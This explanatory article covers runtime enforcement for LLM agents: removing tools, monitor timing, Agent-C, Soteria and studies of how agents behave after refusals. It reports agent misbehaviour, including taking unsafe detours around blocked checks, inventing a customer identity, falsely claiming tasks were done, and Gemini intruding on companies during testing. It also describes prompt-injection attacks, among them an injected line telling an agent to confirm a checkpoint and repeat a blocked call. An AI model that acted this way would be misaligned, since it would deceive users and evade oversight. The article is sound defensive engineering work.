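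Another change on the same date addresses leaks through web addresses. The hosted `web_fetch` tool now loads an address only if it has already appeared somewhere such as a user's message, a search result or a page the tool loaded earlier. Appearing in Claude's own output does not count, so the assistant couldn't write the salaries into a new address and load it. An attacker's page could still offer several links and learn a little from which one the assistant opened, but stealing a spreadsheet this way would be much slower.

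Since 20 October 2026, administrators have been able to turn off web fetch for a whole organisation. After they do, an ordinary request that still lists the tool fails completely. In Managed Agents, only the call to the tool fails, and the agent receives an error and can continue. This is clearly better when a tool is removed in the middle of a task.

Network limits cannot distinguish one email from another. Blocking the mail server would stop `search_mail` as well as `send_email`, and leaving it open allows messages to anyone. Network limits work much better for `run_command`, which can still do tasks such as sorting a spreadsheet without a connection.

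### Combining the five places

| Place | What changes | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The model's instructions | Some mistakes and overreach | Calls by a model that follows an injection |
| Tool list | The definitions that the model receives | Many ordinary proposals to use the tool | A call that names the tool anyway |
| Output mask | The tokens that the model can produce | Any new call to the tool by this model | Other tools with the same effect, and calls from other programs |
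| Executor gate | The calls that run | Forbidden calls that reach the executor | Scripts and programs that go around the executor |
| Credential or network route | What other systems accept | The action itself, whichever program attempts it | Anything that the remaining access still allows |

A removal notice and a check at the executor work well together. The notice lets the assistant plan for a draft, and the check stops the email if the assistant tries to send it anyway. Both are easy to implement, and together they are probably enough for an assistant with only the original six tools. Once the assistant has `run_command`, it also needs a network limit or a credential that cannot send mail.

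Adding layers helps less when they share a weakness. The tool list, the mask and the executor should all use the same permitted set, or the model will make plans that rely on tools it cannot use. But if somebody mislabels `open_page` as read-only, all three will allow it, much as AgenTRIM did with the website visits. A network limit can still block the connection because it doesn't depend on that label.

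## Why the restriction must take effect before the next action

A restriction in the right place still fails if it arrives after the call it should have stopped. The argument for acting before the next call has three steps:

1. A threshold protects only against calls that the executor has not yet run. The office assistant's score reaches 0.7 because it has already opened the budget sheet, and removing `send_email` doesn't take the salaries out of the conversation.
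2. The agent may act again within a second. The supplier's message has already told the assistant to email the sheet to an outsider, so the next call could easily be the harmful one.
3. The new permitted set, A(t+1), therefore has to govern the very next execution.

Suppose the assistant opens the sheet at 10:00:00 and calls `send_email` at 10:00:01. The security team gets an alert, but nobody reads it before the email leaves. A log entry gives investigators a record of the leak, and a rule that applies from the next session protects only what the assistant reads from then on. None of these measures stops the executor from running the call, although alerts and logs are still worth having. An alert would prevent the leak only if the software also paused the agent until somebody responded.

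An agent can also notice its own mistake too late. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported in September that Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies during testing. Ariel Assaraf, head of the software company Coralogix, recounts in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* that the model recognised the mistake and stopped only after it had entered the outside systems.

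The requirement is easy to meet in a simple loop. The software receives a tool result, updates the score and the available tools, and only then passes the result to the model, so the model can't act on the result before the restriction takes effect. Most of the checks described earlier are fast enough for this because they take only milliseconds. A language model acting as judge can take seconds, and most problems start when a developer runs it in the background so that the agent doesn't have to wait.

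### Checking every access

Computer security had this requirement long before there were AI agents. A reference monitor is the part of a system that checks every attempt by a person or program to use something protected. The idea came out of work in the early 1970s for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the conclusions of a panel that was worried about malicious users running their own programs on such a machine. The panel wanted controls on what each user did and on what the operating system did on a user's behalf.

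A reference monitor has to run on every access, resist tampering and be simple enough for people to verify. The first requirement, known as complete mediation, means that once a tool is removed, the executor must compare each call with the set of tools permitted at that moment. Checking only at the start of the session, or once per model reply, would leave some calls unchecked. The executor must also check any calls that a scheduler, a retry routine or a second agent may make on the assistant's behalf.

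### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what a monitor can achieve if it watches a program's steps and stops the program when the next step would break a rule. His result is that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. These are rules that nothing bad ever happens, where each violation occurs at a definite step and nothing afterwards can repair it. If σ is a run of the program and σ[..i] is its first *i* steps, then for a safety property:

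σ breaks the rule ⇒ for some *i*, σ[..i] followed by any continuation also breaks it

One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states:

| Current state | Step the program is about to take | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| No file read | Read a file | Allows it and changes the state to "file read" |
| No file read | Anything else, including sending | Allows it |
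| File read | Send a message | Stops the program |
| File read | Anything else | Allows it |

This is very close to removing `send_email` once the assistant has opened the budget sheet. A threshold on a risk score works the same way if the score depends only on what has happened so far. In both cases, the monitor must receive each step before the program takes it.

Schneider notes that a monitor could notify the program and let it take a different step instead of stopping it entirely, and that this option would not change which rules monitors can enforce. The software can therefore refuse the email and let the assistant save a draft without weakening the rule against sending.

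Other rules for the office assistant are harder to enforce:

| Rule | Can the software enforce it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Send nothing after opening a salary file | Yes, by refusing calls | The forbidden call is identifiable before it runs |
| Reply to every supplier eventually | No | A missing reply could always come later, and refusing calls doesn't produce one |
| Reply to every supplier within an hour | No | The software can't stop the clock |
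| Log each email straight after sending it | Only if it can hold or add actions | An email without a log entry breaks the rule until the entry appears |
| Never let the salaries influence a message | Only through a stricter rule | One run doesn't show what the assistant would have written without them |

The last row helps explain why removing tools causes false blocks. Schneider points out that monitors meant to prevent information from leaking enforce a stricter rule. Removing `send_email` enforces such a rule, because it blocks the harmless reply about the delivery date along with the leak.

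The guarantee also depends on identifying every way to send a message, including those that Schneider describes as "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Mislabelling `open_page` as read-only, for example, would defeat the rule. The assistant also must not be able to access the monitor's records, because it could otherwise use `run_command` to lower its own score.

Monitors can enforce more rules if they can hold actions back or add new ones. *More Enforceable Security Policies* describes such monitors, and Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), extended the theory to programs that may never stop. Their monitor reports to the program that its actions have succeeded but holds them back until the whole sequence is acceptable, much as a database does with a transaction. It can enforce what they call infinite renewal properties,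 which an endless run satisfies exactly when it keeps returning to points at which everything so far is acceptable.

In the logging example, the software could hold the email until the log entry is ready and then carry out both. A developer can often avoid this complication by reversing the order. "No email without an earlier log entry" is a safety property, so an ordinary gate can enforce it.

In an email example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor can't pretend to send a message, wait for a real answer, see what the program does with it and then undo the sending. Software can hold a message before it leaves, as delayed sending does, but any decision to block it has to come before it reaches anyone else's system.

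Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The developer's software can usually only observe a web search that Anthropic runs on its own servers, so it has to remove the search tool before sending the request.

### Agent-C

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and concluded that monitoring an agent while it runs is the most mature way to enforce rules on it, but they found that its guarantees covered only single steps or short sequences. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to go beyond that limit with Agent-C, which checks each proposed call against everything the agent has done so far.

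Agent-C keeps a trace that lists every call with its arguments and output, along with relevant facts from the tools' databases. The developer writes rules about the trace. A `Before` rule requires one call to come before another, an `After` rule requires a call to follow another, and a `Forall` rule restricts every call to a tool. An `Exists` rule requires a certain call to occur, and a `Seq` rule requires two calls to occur in a given order.

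When the model proposes a call, Agent-C does the following:

1. It looks up any facts that the rules need, such as who owns an order.
2. It adds the proposed call to the end of the trace.
3. It translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together.
4. If they can, the call runs and its output joins the trace.
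5. If they can't, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. After a set number of failures, it records an error that the model can read at the next step.

In one test, a customer asked a shop's agent to return a camera. Under DynaGuard, a defence in which a language model judges whether the agent is following the policy, the agent looked up her order and disclosed its details without checking who she was. The Agent-C rule requires the agent to have already found the customer by email, and that customer must own the order. In another test, a customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its prompt prohibited it. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

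For the office assistant, a developer could write:

```
not Seq(read_file(path = p), p == "budget.xlsx",
        send_email(to = r), True)
```

This rule prohibits any call to `send_email` after a call to `read_file` on the budget sheet. Once the assistant has opened the sheet, `send_email` is not permitted for the rest of the session, even though no one has edited the tool list. The refund rule, by contrast, refuses a refund to the wrong account but leaves the refund tool available.

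`After` rules have the weakness that Schneider's theory predicts. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, Agent-C lets the agent open a file because the agent could still close it later. If the agent then finishes without closing the file, Agent-C can only end the run with an error.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. They used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. For each setting, they added 17 attacks, in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. Each cell shows two percentages, first for an unrestricted agent and then for an agent with Agent-C.

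| Model and setting | Ordinary runs that followed the policy | Ordinary tasks completed within the policy | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 → 100 | 76.5 → 80.5 | 29.4 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 → 100 | 42.0 → 43.5 | 11.8 → 0 |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9 → 100 | 71.0 → 73.6 | 3.9 → 0 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 → 100 | 38.0 → 42.8 | 2.0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7 → 100 | 25.5 → 53.3 | 13.7 → 0 |
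| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 → 100 | 17.3 → 35.8 | 5.9 → 0 |

Agent-C's perfect scores for following the policy are less impressive than they look, because it can't run a call that breaks the rules, and the rules are translated from the same policy. The tests include few attacks, and these come from the user rather than from text hidden in a tool's output. The increase in completed tasks is better evidence that the method is useful. One likely reason for the increase is that a refused call gives the model a chance to take the missing step, such as identifying the customer. AgentSpec completed slightly more tasks in one comparison, 38.7% of the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, but its agent followed the policy in only 79.3% of runs.

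Agent-C also slows the agent down. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 for the unrestricted agent. Z3 can take up to two minutes per check. The published procedure runs a call only if Z3 confirms that the formulas can all be true at once. Agent-C should therefore fail closed, refusing the call if a check times out.

Someone still has to translate the policy correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a set of retail rules from the plain-English policy, and with the smaller Qwen3-8B, these rules gave the same results as the hand-written ones. But Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

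Agent-C's guarantee also depends on its formal model, which assumes that calls happen one at a time and that no other process changes the tools' data, but many agents violate both assumptions.

### When the monitor lags behind

If a background monitor takes *d* seconds to update the score and the agent makes *r* calls a second, up to *r* × *d* calls can run under the old permitted set. With a lag of 2 seconds and 5 calls a second, that is 10 calls.

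A single assistant rarely makes 5 calls a second, but 20 agents reach that rate if each makes one call every 4 seconds. One assistant calling every 4 seconds would make 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 calls during the 2-second lag, or roughly an even chance of one call. That is still a concern because one email is enough to leak the salaries, and the hidden instruction makes an email a likely next call.

The remedy is to make outward calls wait for the monitor. The executor tracks which tool results the agent has received and which of them the monitor has scored. It holds any `send_email` or `share_file` call until the monitor has scored them all, then checks that the tool is still in the permitted set before running it. Searches and drafts can continue in the meantime. The supplier task has only one outward call, so the wait adds at most 2 seconds to it. If the monitor crashes, outward calls should keep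 waiting or fail.

### Parallel and queued calls

Models can propose several calls in one reply, and many executors run them in parallel. Suppose the assistant has read the supplier's message, so its score is 0.3. It then proposes `read_file` on the budget sheet and a `send_email` that attaches the same file by name. The executor checks both calls at a score of 0.3 and allows them. Opening the sheet raises the score to 0.7, but the email may already have been sent by then.

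Running the calls one at a time and checking the score before each one helps if `read_file` comes first, but if `send_email` comes first, the score is still 0.3 when the assistant sends the attachment. The gate therefore also has to count the risk in the proposed call itself, treating an attachment as a file the assistant has read. Agent-C similarly adds a proposed call to the trace before judging it. Harmless searches can still run in parallel, so the agent loses little speed.

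A queued call can become outdated in the same way. The assistant might schedule an email for 17:00 while its score is 0.3, then open the budget sheet at 10:05. If the software checks permission only when the email enters the queue, the email will still go out at 17:00, even though `send_email` left the permitted set hours earlier. The executor should check again just before it runs the call and before it retries a failed call.

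When the software removes a tool, it should also cancel or, usually better, suspend queued calls to that tool. An email that the assistant wrote before opening the budget sheet can't contain anything it learned from the sheet, so cancelling the call could block a harmless email. But the supplier's hidden instruction may already have influenced the text, so the employee should review the email before it goes out.

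This works only if the developer controls the queue. If the assistant uses the mail provider's own "send later" feature, the provider will send the message without passing it through the executor again. The software must either cancel the message through the provider or treat scheduling an email as sending one.

### Sub-agents with an old permitted set

A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. Suppose the assistant starts one to handle the supplier's correspondence and gives it a copy of the permitted set, which still includes `send_email`. The assistant then opens the budget sheet and loses `send_email`, but the sub-agent keeps it. The assistant can then pass the salaries to the sub-agent in an ordinary-looking request.

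Risk can also pass from a sub-agent to the assistant. If the sub-agent opens the budget sheet and returns a summary, the assistant may have the salaries while its own score is still 0.3. An agent's score therefore has to rise when it receives sensitive information from another agent. The simplest method is to use one shared score for all the agents working on a task, although this will also take tools away from sub-agents that never received the salaries.

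Version numbers let the executor detect calls based on an old copy of the permitted set. Suppose set 7 includes `send_email` and set 8 doesn't. Each call carries the number of the set the sub-agent had when it proposed the call, and the executor refuses any outward call with a number below 8. The sub-agent then has to fetch the new set and reconsider its plan.

This works well with a single executor. If tools run on several machines, one of them may have an old copy of the set and still treat 7 as the latest number. Each copy could expire after one second, and a machine that can't renew its copy should block outward calls. That reduces *d* to about one second. Sending every outward call through one executor removes the remaining gap but may create a bottleneck.

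### Changes between the check and the call

Even with one executor, the permitted set can change after the check and before the call runs. The executor might find `send_email` in the permitted set, and a twentieth of a second later another result might raise the score to 0.7. If the executor then sends the email, it is relying on an outdated check. To prevent this, the developer can use a lock to keep the permitted set from changing between the check and the start of the call.

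The data can change too. The gate might allow the assistant to share the project plan because it contains only delivery dates. If a colleague pastes the salaries into the plan before it is shared, the supplier receives salaries that the gate didn't check. Sharing a fixed copy of the version that passed prevents this. Human approval makes the problem worse because an hour may pass between the request and the answer, so the executor needs to check again after approval.

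None of these measures can recall a message that the mail server has already accepted. Whether to interrupt calls already running is a separate decision, because stopping one halfway can itself cause harm. For example, a half-finished transfer between two accounts may be worse than a completed one.

### When undoing the action later is enough

A reasonable objection to making an agent wait for a check before every action is that, if the software can undo an action completely, it may be more efficient to let the action through, look for problems afterwards and reverse it if it caused any.

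Let *k* be the cost of checking an action beforehand, *u* the cost of undoing it and *p* the chance that it needs undoing. If later checks find every bad action, checking them costs nothing extra, and a bad action does no harm before then, undoing is cheaper when

p × u < k

Suppose a check would delay each draft by 2 seconds, and finding and deleting a bad draft takes the employee 60 seconds. If her time and the assistant's are equally valuable, deleting bad drafts afterward is better as long as fewer than one draft in 30 is bad. Her time is probably more valuable, which lowers that limit, but most assistants should still produce bad drafts much less often than that. Any good drafts the check blocked by mistake would be another reason to delete bad ones afterward instead.

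In the interview with Help Net Security, Assaraf describes a similar problem with human approval. In his experience, an agent that needs approval for every action that touches a live system is nearly useless during an emergency. He recommends letting approved kinds of reading run automatically, checking reversible changes more tightly, and requiring human approval only for actions that are irreversible or could do widespread damage. He gives no figures, but the division makes sense for an office assistant too.

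The objection holds for drafts, edits to a file with a version history and private calendar entries, but not for sent emails or completed payments. A calendar entry stops being reversible once an invitation goes out to a guest, as does a shared file once somebody has opened it.

Some actions can be undone but do harm in the meantime. In RATION's example of repeated restarts, each restart is easy to recover from, but customers can't use the service until the restarts stop. A change also becomes harder to undo once other work depends on it. If the assistant puts a wrong delivery date in the project plan and a colleague books a lorry for that day, restoring the old plan won't cancel the booking.

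For the office assistant, the two approaches work well together. Drafts and edits can proceed while the monitor is still checking earlier actions, but outward calls wait until it has finished. If the monitor finds a problem, the software removes the outward tools and restores the affected drafts and files from saved copies. The assistant must not be able to change or delete those copies, which takes some care to ensure if it also has `run_command`.

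## How an agent behaves after it loses a tool

After the software removes `send_email` and `share_file`, the agent can't use either tool to send the salaries outside the company, but its loop continues. The employee still expects a reply, and the conversation still contains many steps towards sending one. Models differ greatly in what they propose next, and the proposal also depends on what the software tells the model about the removal.

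Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which single calls were refused, so it applies only partly to a tool that is gone for the rest of the session. An agent can often succeed after a single refusal by correcting the call or first meeting a missing requirement, but once the tool is removed, no version of the call will run.

### What the agent may do next

The best reaction is to replan. The assistant gives up on sending the email, calls `create_draft` and tells the employee that a draft reply is waiting for her. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes a successful example. An airline agent proposed changing a customer's flights without checking the customer's identity, and a verifier rejected the call. The agent apologised, asked for a passport number or an email address and postcode, and then completed the change properly.

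The agent may instead repeat the call. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tests a system of formally verified rules for tool calls. When the system refused calls without explanation, Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions, or about 1.9 attempts per action. If the software has deleted the tool from the list, a repeated call names a tool that no longer exists. This is harmless as long as the executor checks each call against the permitted set and returns an error that the model can use.

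More worryingly, the agent may look for another route to the same effect. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to scan a file and confirm its authorization before uploading it. If the scanner is down, the agent might use a second scanner, which is safe, or deliver the file by calling an upload tool directly, which is unsafe because it skips the check. The number of such routes left to the office assistant depends mainly on whether the developer labelled every outward tool correctly.

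Agents can also behave unsafely when the obstacle isn't a security measure. When a requested web page was missing in tests by Du and colleagues, even an agent whose tools had been cut down in advance behaved unsafely in 75.0% of runs. When a web service returned a "too many requests" error instead, an undefended agent behaved unsafely in 11.1% of runs. In a case from Sah and colleagues, a customer did not want to share identifying details, so the agent made up an identity and looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test database accepted it, and the benchmark scored the task as a success.

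The agent may also falsely claim that it has finished. The assistant writes "I've replied to the supplier" when it has only saved a draft, so the employee doesn't look for the draft and the supplier hears nothing. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stop when they should, does not count a stop as genuine if the agent works around a failed tool and presents the result as complete, or makes up the missing information. An application can limit the damage by taking the status from the executor's records and displaying "Not sent" beside the reply, whatever the model has written.

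Finally, the agent may stop. *AgentAbstain* counts a stop as good if the agent reports which tool failed and states that the task is incomplete. An agent can also pass by clearly marking the parts of its output that it could not verify. But if an assistant stops as soon as it loses `send_email`, the user doesn't get a draft that the assistant could easily have written.

### What the software should tell the agent

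A developer has three main options when removing the two outward tools.

| Notice | What the model receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Silent removal | A shorter tool list and nothing else | The model has no explanation for the missing tools and no reason to expect that sending is forbidden by other routes |
| Bare refusal | "Refused: this tool is not available" when it calls one | The message could describe a temporary fault, which invites a retry |
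| Refusal with reason and options | That sending and sharing are off for this session because of what it has read, that drafting still works, and that it should report the reply as unsent | The message may help an attacker |

*LEANGUARD* directly compares the last two, although for single refusals. Across five models, adding feedback to the refusal reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. Qwen3.5-2B's attempts per refused action fell from 1.9 to 1.4. The share of refused actions that the agent later carried out after meeting the missing requirement rose from 5.5% to 9.1% (p = 0.02).

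The effect on whole tasks was smaller. The success rate rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.13). Four of the five models improved, by 2.2 to 5.8 points, while Qwen3.8-27B fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. The feedback probably did not cause that fall, because in 35 of the 43 tasks that this model solved only without feedback, the version with feedback never received a refusal.

Much of the benefit came from refusals that named a requirement the agent could meet, such as looking up the user or obtaining a confirmation. A removed tool has no such requirement, so the removal notice has to list the remaining tools instead, and it should state plainly that retrying won't help.

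An agent's behavior also depends on where the message appears. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) studied agents that answer questions with a search tool, including questions that the available documents could not answer. With an ordinary search tool, three of the agents declined to answer an average of 24.4% of these questions. The rate rose to 32.3% with an instruction in the prompt and to 83.7% when the tool itself returned a refusal with an explanation. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the prompt instruction had the larger effect. They declined 1.4% of the time with the ordinary tool, 3.2% when the tool returned a refusal and 17.3% with the instruction in the prompt.

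These agents had to admit ignorance, which is different from giving up on an email, so the percentages may not carry over. Still, the models responded differently, and a more capable model is evidently not always more responsive to a refusal, which is a good reason to put the notice in both places. The application can add a message to the conversation when it removes the tools, and the executor can return the same text if the model calls a removed tool anyway.

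The notice should also cover the final report. Under a prompt in *When Tools Fail* (2026), the agent may report a step as completed only if it called the tool and received the result. If no available tool or approach can accomplish a required step, the agent must stop and say which step failed and why. The office assistant needs an exception to the second rule for drafting, or it will stop too early.

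The executor should never return a false success. If it silently replaces a `send_email` call with `create_draft` and returns "done", the assistant will tell the employee that the email was sent.

### What a detailed refusal gives away

A serious objection to explaining refusals is that explanations reveal the rule. If the executor answers "blocked because the risk score is 0.7 and the limit is 0.6", an attacker who can see the agent's output learns how much reading the system allows. If it answers "at most three emails per task", the attacker will plan to send only two. The attacker doesn't need access to the employee's session to learn this, because anyone with an account on the same product can trigger refusals in their own session.

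Du and colleagues' tests of RATION, their risk-counting system, included automated attackers that received a description of the defence and the notices it had produced in earlier attempts. RATION allows an agent to propose a held call again if the call is necessary, and a handwritten attack exploited this. The injected text told the agent to answer yes if a checkpoint asked whether the action was required, and to repeat the identical call.

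That attack succeeded in only 0.6% of telecom cases, but it was weak even against an undefended agent, where it succeeded 9.0% of the time. The stronger automated attacks succeeded by rewriting tool descriptions instead. There is therefore no sign that the notices were the weak point, but the experiment can't settle the question because no group of attackers worked without the notices.

A refusal message can be dangerous if it includes a way to get past the refusal. For example, "Confirm the recipient first" is safe only if the employee, and not injected text, can give the confirmation. A notice that a tool is off for the whole session includes no condition to fake, so it can be clearer than a refusal of one call.

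For the office assistant, a reasonable compromise is to tell the model which tools are off and for how long, what it can still do, and, in general terms, why the tools were removed. The score, the threshold, the weights and the phrase that triggered a detector belong in the log, where a reviewer can read them and the model can't repeat them.

### The Verifier Tax: blocked actions and unsafe successes

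If agents recovered well from refusals, blocking unsafe actions would produce safely completed tasks. Sah and colleagues tested whether it does. They compared three designs on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, the same ones on which Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C:

- The first agent is a single model whose calls run immediately.
- Triad adds a planner and a verifier, both played by the same model. The verifier can reject a call and explain why, but it has no copy of the company's policy.
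- Triad-Safety is the same except that the verifier also receives the policy rules.

Two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, ran every task three times under each design, for 2,970 runs in total. A task counted as safely completed if the final database was correct and the agent had broken no rules, such as the rule against making up a customer number. Each cell shows the percentage of tasks completed, then the percentage completed safely.

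| Model and domain | Single model | Triad | Triad-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 / 0.0 | 25.3 / 0.7 | 23.3 / 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 / 0.0 | 20.0 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 / 0.7 | 26.0 / 5.3 | 25.3 / 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 / 2.6 | 5.5 / 4.4 | 5.5 / 2.9 |

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier caught 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's rule-breaking proposals in retail, yet almost none of the model's tasks ended safely. They conclude that verifiers can detect violations but agents can't find a permitted alternative.

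The table supports the narrower conclusion that the agents did badly at the tasks with or without refusals, and that blocking didn't improve their performance. Safe completion was already close to zero before any blocking, so blocking can't have caused the low rate. Blocking didn't reduce overall completion much either. After at least one policy rejection, the agents completed between 6.0% and 26.2% of tasks, depending on the model and domain, which is close to their completion rate across all runs.

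Giving the agents more turns helped them complete more tasks but did not make them safer. With GPT-OSS-20B in the airline tasks, Triad-Safety completed 9.3% at five turns, against 16.0% for the single model, and 22.0% at 15 turns, against 22.7%. GLM-4-9B kept improving up to its limit of 30 turns. In a separate test on retail tasks, Sah and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's limit in stages from 10 turns to 80. Completion rose from 3.2% at 15 turns to 5.2% at 30 and then stopped rising, while safe completion stayed at about zero throughout.

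This test lengthened the conversation without changing the tasks, so it shows only that running out of turns was not the main obstacle. Its results are also hard to reconcile with the main runs, in which the same model completed about 21% of the retail tasks at 15 turns. Sah and colleagues say the two sets of runs are not directly comparable because the simulated customers behaved randomly, but that hardly explains a sixfold gap.

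The "tax" in the title refers to the extra work, as Triad-Safety used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the single model. Most of that increase probably comes from running a planner and a verifier at every turn, and a simple check in code would avoid it. Dantas and colleagues call the link between blocking actions and completing tasks safely the most consequential finding in their survey, but warn that it is based on this one study and needs independent replication.

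### When simple checks raised task success

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) obtained a much more encouraging result with four checks written in ordinary code. They used the airline tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The benchmark's tools carry out any well-formed request, including a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. The agent then reports success and no error appears, even though the booking is wrong. These silent failures made up 78% of all failures in their runs.

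Each check reads the proposed call and the current database, then either allows the call or rejects it and gives a reason. One blocks cancellations that the fare rules don't allow. The others cover baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and writes to records the agent hasn't read yet.

With GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. A repeat with 750 new runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, with its chance of solving a task in all five attempts rising from 8.0% to 26.0%.

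The gain came mainly from tasks where a check fired:

| Tasks | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| 26 tasks where a check fired | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| 24 tasks where none fired | 46.7% | 51.7% |

The second difference is small enough to be due to chance. The checks helped most clearly on a task in which the user gave false information to get a forbidden cancellation. The agent solved this task in all 16 runs with the checks and in at most one run without them. The check worked because it used the booking record in the database rather than the user's claims.

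This also helps explain why the result differs from that of The Verifier Tax. When the right outcome is to leave the booking alone, the refusal achieves that, and the agent has nothing to recover from. Many of the retail tasks in The Verifier Tax needed a fact the agent didn't have, such as a genuine customer number, which a refusal can't supply. Removing `send_email` is closer to those retail tasks, because the employee asked for something to happen.

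The checks also failed in some cases. In task 39, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five runs. The baggage check blocked 42 calls, only 2 of them correctly, while the cancellation check was right in all 161 calls it blocked. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation check with nearly all of the improvement. But in a test of five checks, removing the cancellation check lowered success by only 2 points, while removing any one of the other four raised it by 3 to 6, so the evidence on individual checks is rather noisy.

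The checks helped little in two other settings. The retail tools in τ²-bench already reject most forbidden requests, and the checks lowered success from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues trace most of the drop to a bug that blocked retries the agent had already corrected. On BFCL, a test of function calling, the check never fired in 200 tasks.

GPT-5.2, a stronger model, still proposed forbidden changes in 43 of 250 runs. The checks raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6% but made results worse on three tasks. Nobody has repeated this test, and Reddy and colleagues wrote the checks and tested them on the same tasks. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the reasons given in the refusals, which they didn't test separately.

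### Soteria: a plan to return to after a block

After a refusal, the agent has to work out an alternative by itself. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) prepares the alternatives in advance. Before any tool runs, a model writes a plan as a flowchart. Each box is a stage of the task, each arrow is a tool call or a decision, and each decision has an explicit condition. A program called Dafny then tries to prove that the plan follows the policy on every path, that each call has valid inputs and that the plan can't get stuck. If the proof fails, the model gets the reason and up to eight chances to repair the plan.

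One example is a plan for cancelling a flight booking. The plan looks up the reservation, calculates how long ago the customer made it, and cancels it if that was within 24 hours. The verifier rejects this plan for not checking whether the customer has already flown.

While the agent works, Soteria shows it the remaining part of the flowchart as a worklist. If the booking is 26 hours old, the branch that cancels it disappears. A separate monitor checks every call before it runs and blocks any that would break a rule. After a block, the agent can look for a permitted next step in the worklist. If there is none, it has to improvise, using the reason for the block as a guide.

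He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models, against an agent without protection and three other defences. A run succeeded if the agent completed the task without breaking any rule. On average, Soteria's success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternative. With Claude Opus 4.6, success rose from 56.0% to 88.0% on the airline tasks and from 46.5% to 90.4% on the retail tasks. Agents using Soteria broke no rules in any run, as one would expect when the monitor and the scoring use the same rules.

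Part of Soteria's advantage comes from the definition of success, which gives the other systems no credit for a task completed with a violation. If violations are ignored, GPT-5.4-mini completed 60.0% of the airline tasks with either Soteria or AgentSpec. On Toolathlon, a set of long tasks with files and documents, Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% without protection and 18.6% with Soteria. The large gains in completion regardless of violations were with the two Claude models on the airline and retail tasks.

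It is also unclear how much the worklist helps after a block. He et al. added the parts of Soteria one at a time. On the airline tasks, an agent using GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 44% of the time with an unverified plan, 46% with verification added, 50% with reusable sub-plans added, and 60% with the monitor added. They never ran the monitor without the plan, which would show how much the plan helps the agent recover.

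Soteria's rules took a few hours of work for each benchmark, and He and colleagues corrected some of them while auditing the results. An airline task with Opus 4.6 cost $0.80 instead of $0.32, because Soteria makes a new plan each time the customer writes. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, Soteria cost less than half as much as the alternatives with the same model.

A developer can use the idea without the proofs. From the start, the plan for the supplier reply can tell the assistant to send the reply if sending is permitted, and otherwise to save a draft and report it as unsent. When the software removes `send_email`, the assistant already has its next step.

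### What removing too much costs

Du and colleagues compared RATION with Tool Filter, AgentDojo's method of choosing the tools before the task starts. Each cell shows the percentage without a defence, followed by the percentage with Tool Filter.

| Benchmark | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7 → 11.2 | 65.7 → 27.3 | 80.7 → 29.0 |
| AgentDyn | 53.7 → 0.0 | 55.1 → 0.0 | 68.3 → 0.0 |
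| AgentDojo | 62.5 → 3.4 | 58.2 → 23.8 | 86.0 → 34.5 |
| Agent Security Bench | 46.8 → 9.5 | 47.5 → 47.5 | 77.8 → 56.8 |

On AgentDyn, whose open-ended tasks make it hard to choose tools in advance, no attack succeeded, but the agent also completed no tasks. On DTap, Tool Filter stopped more attacks than RATION did, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as it did without a defence.

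Tool Filter has no risk score and no threshold, and it never removes a tool partway through a task. These figures therefore don't measure threshold removal. They give a rough outer limit on what it could cost, because a session that never crosses the threshold keeps all its tools. Let *f* be the share of legitimate sessions that cross the threshold, U₀ the success rate with every tool, and U₁ the rate after a removal. Average success is then

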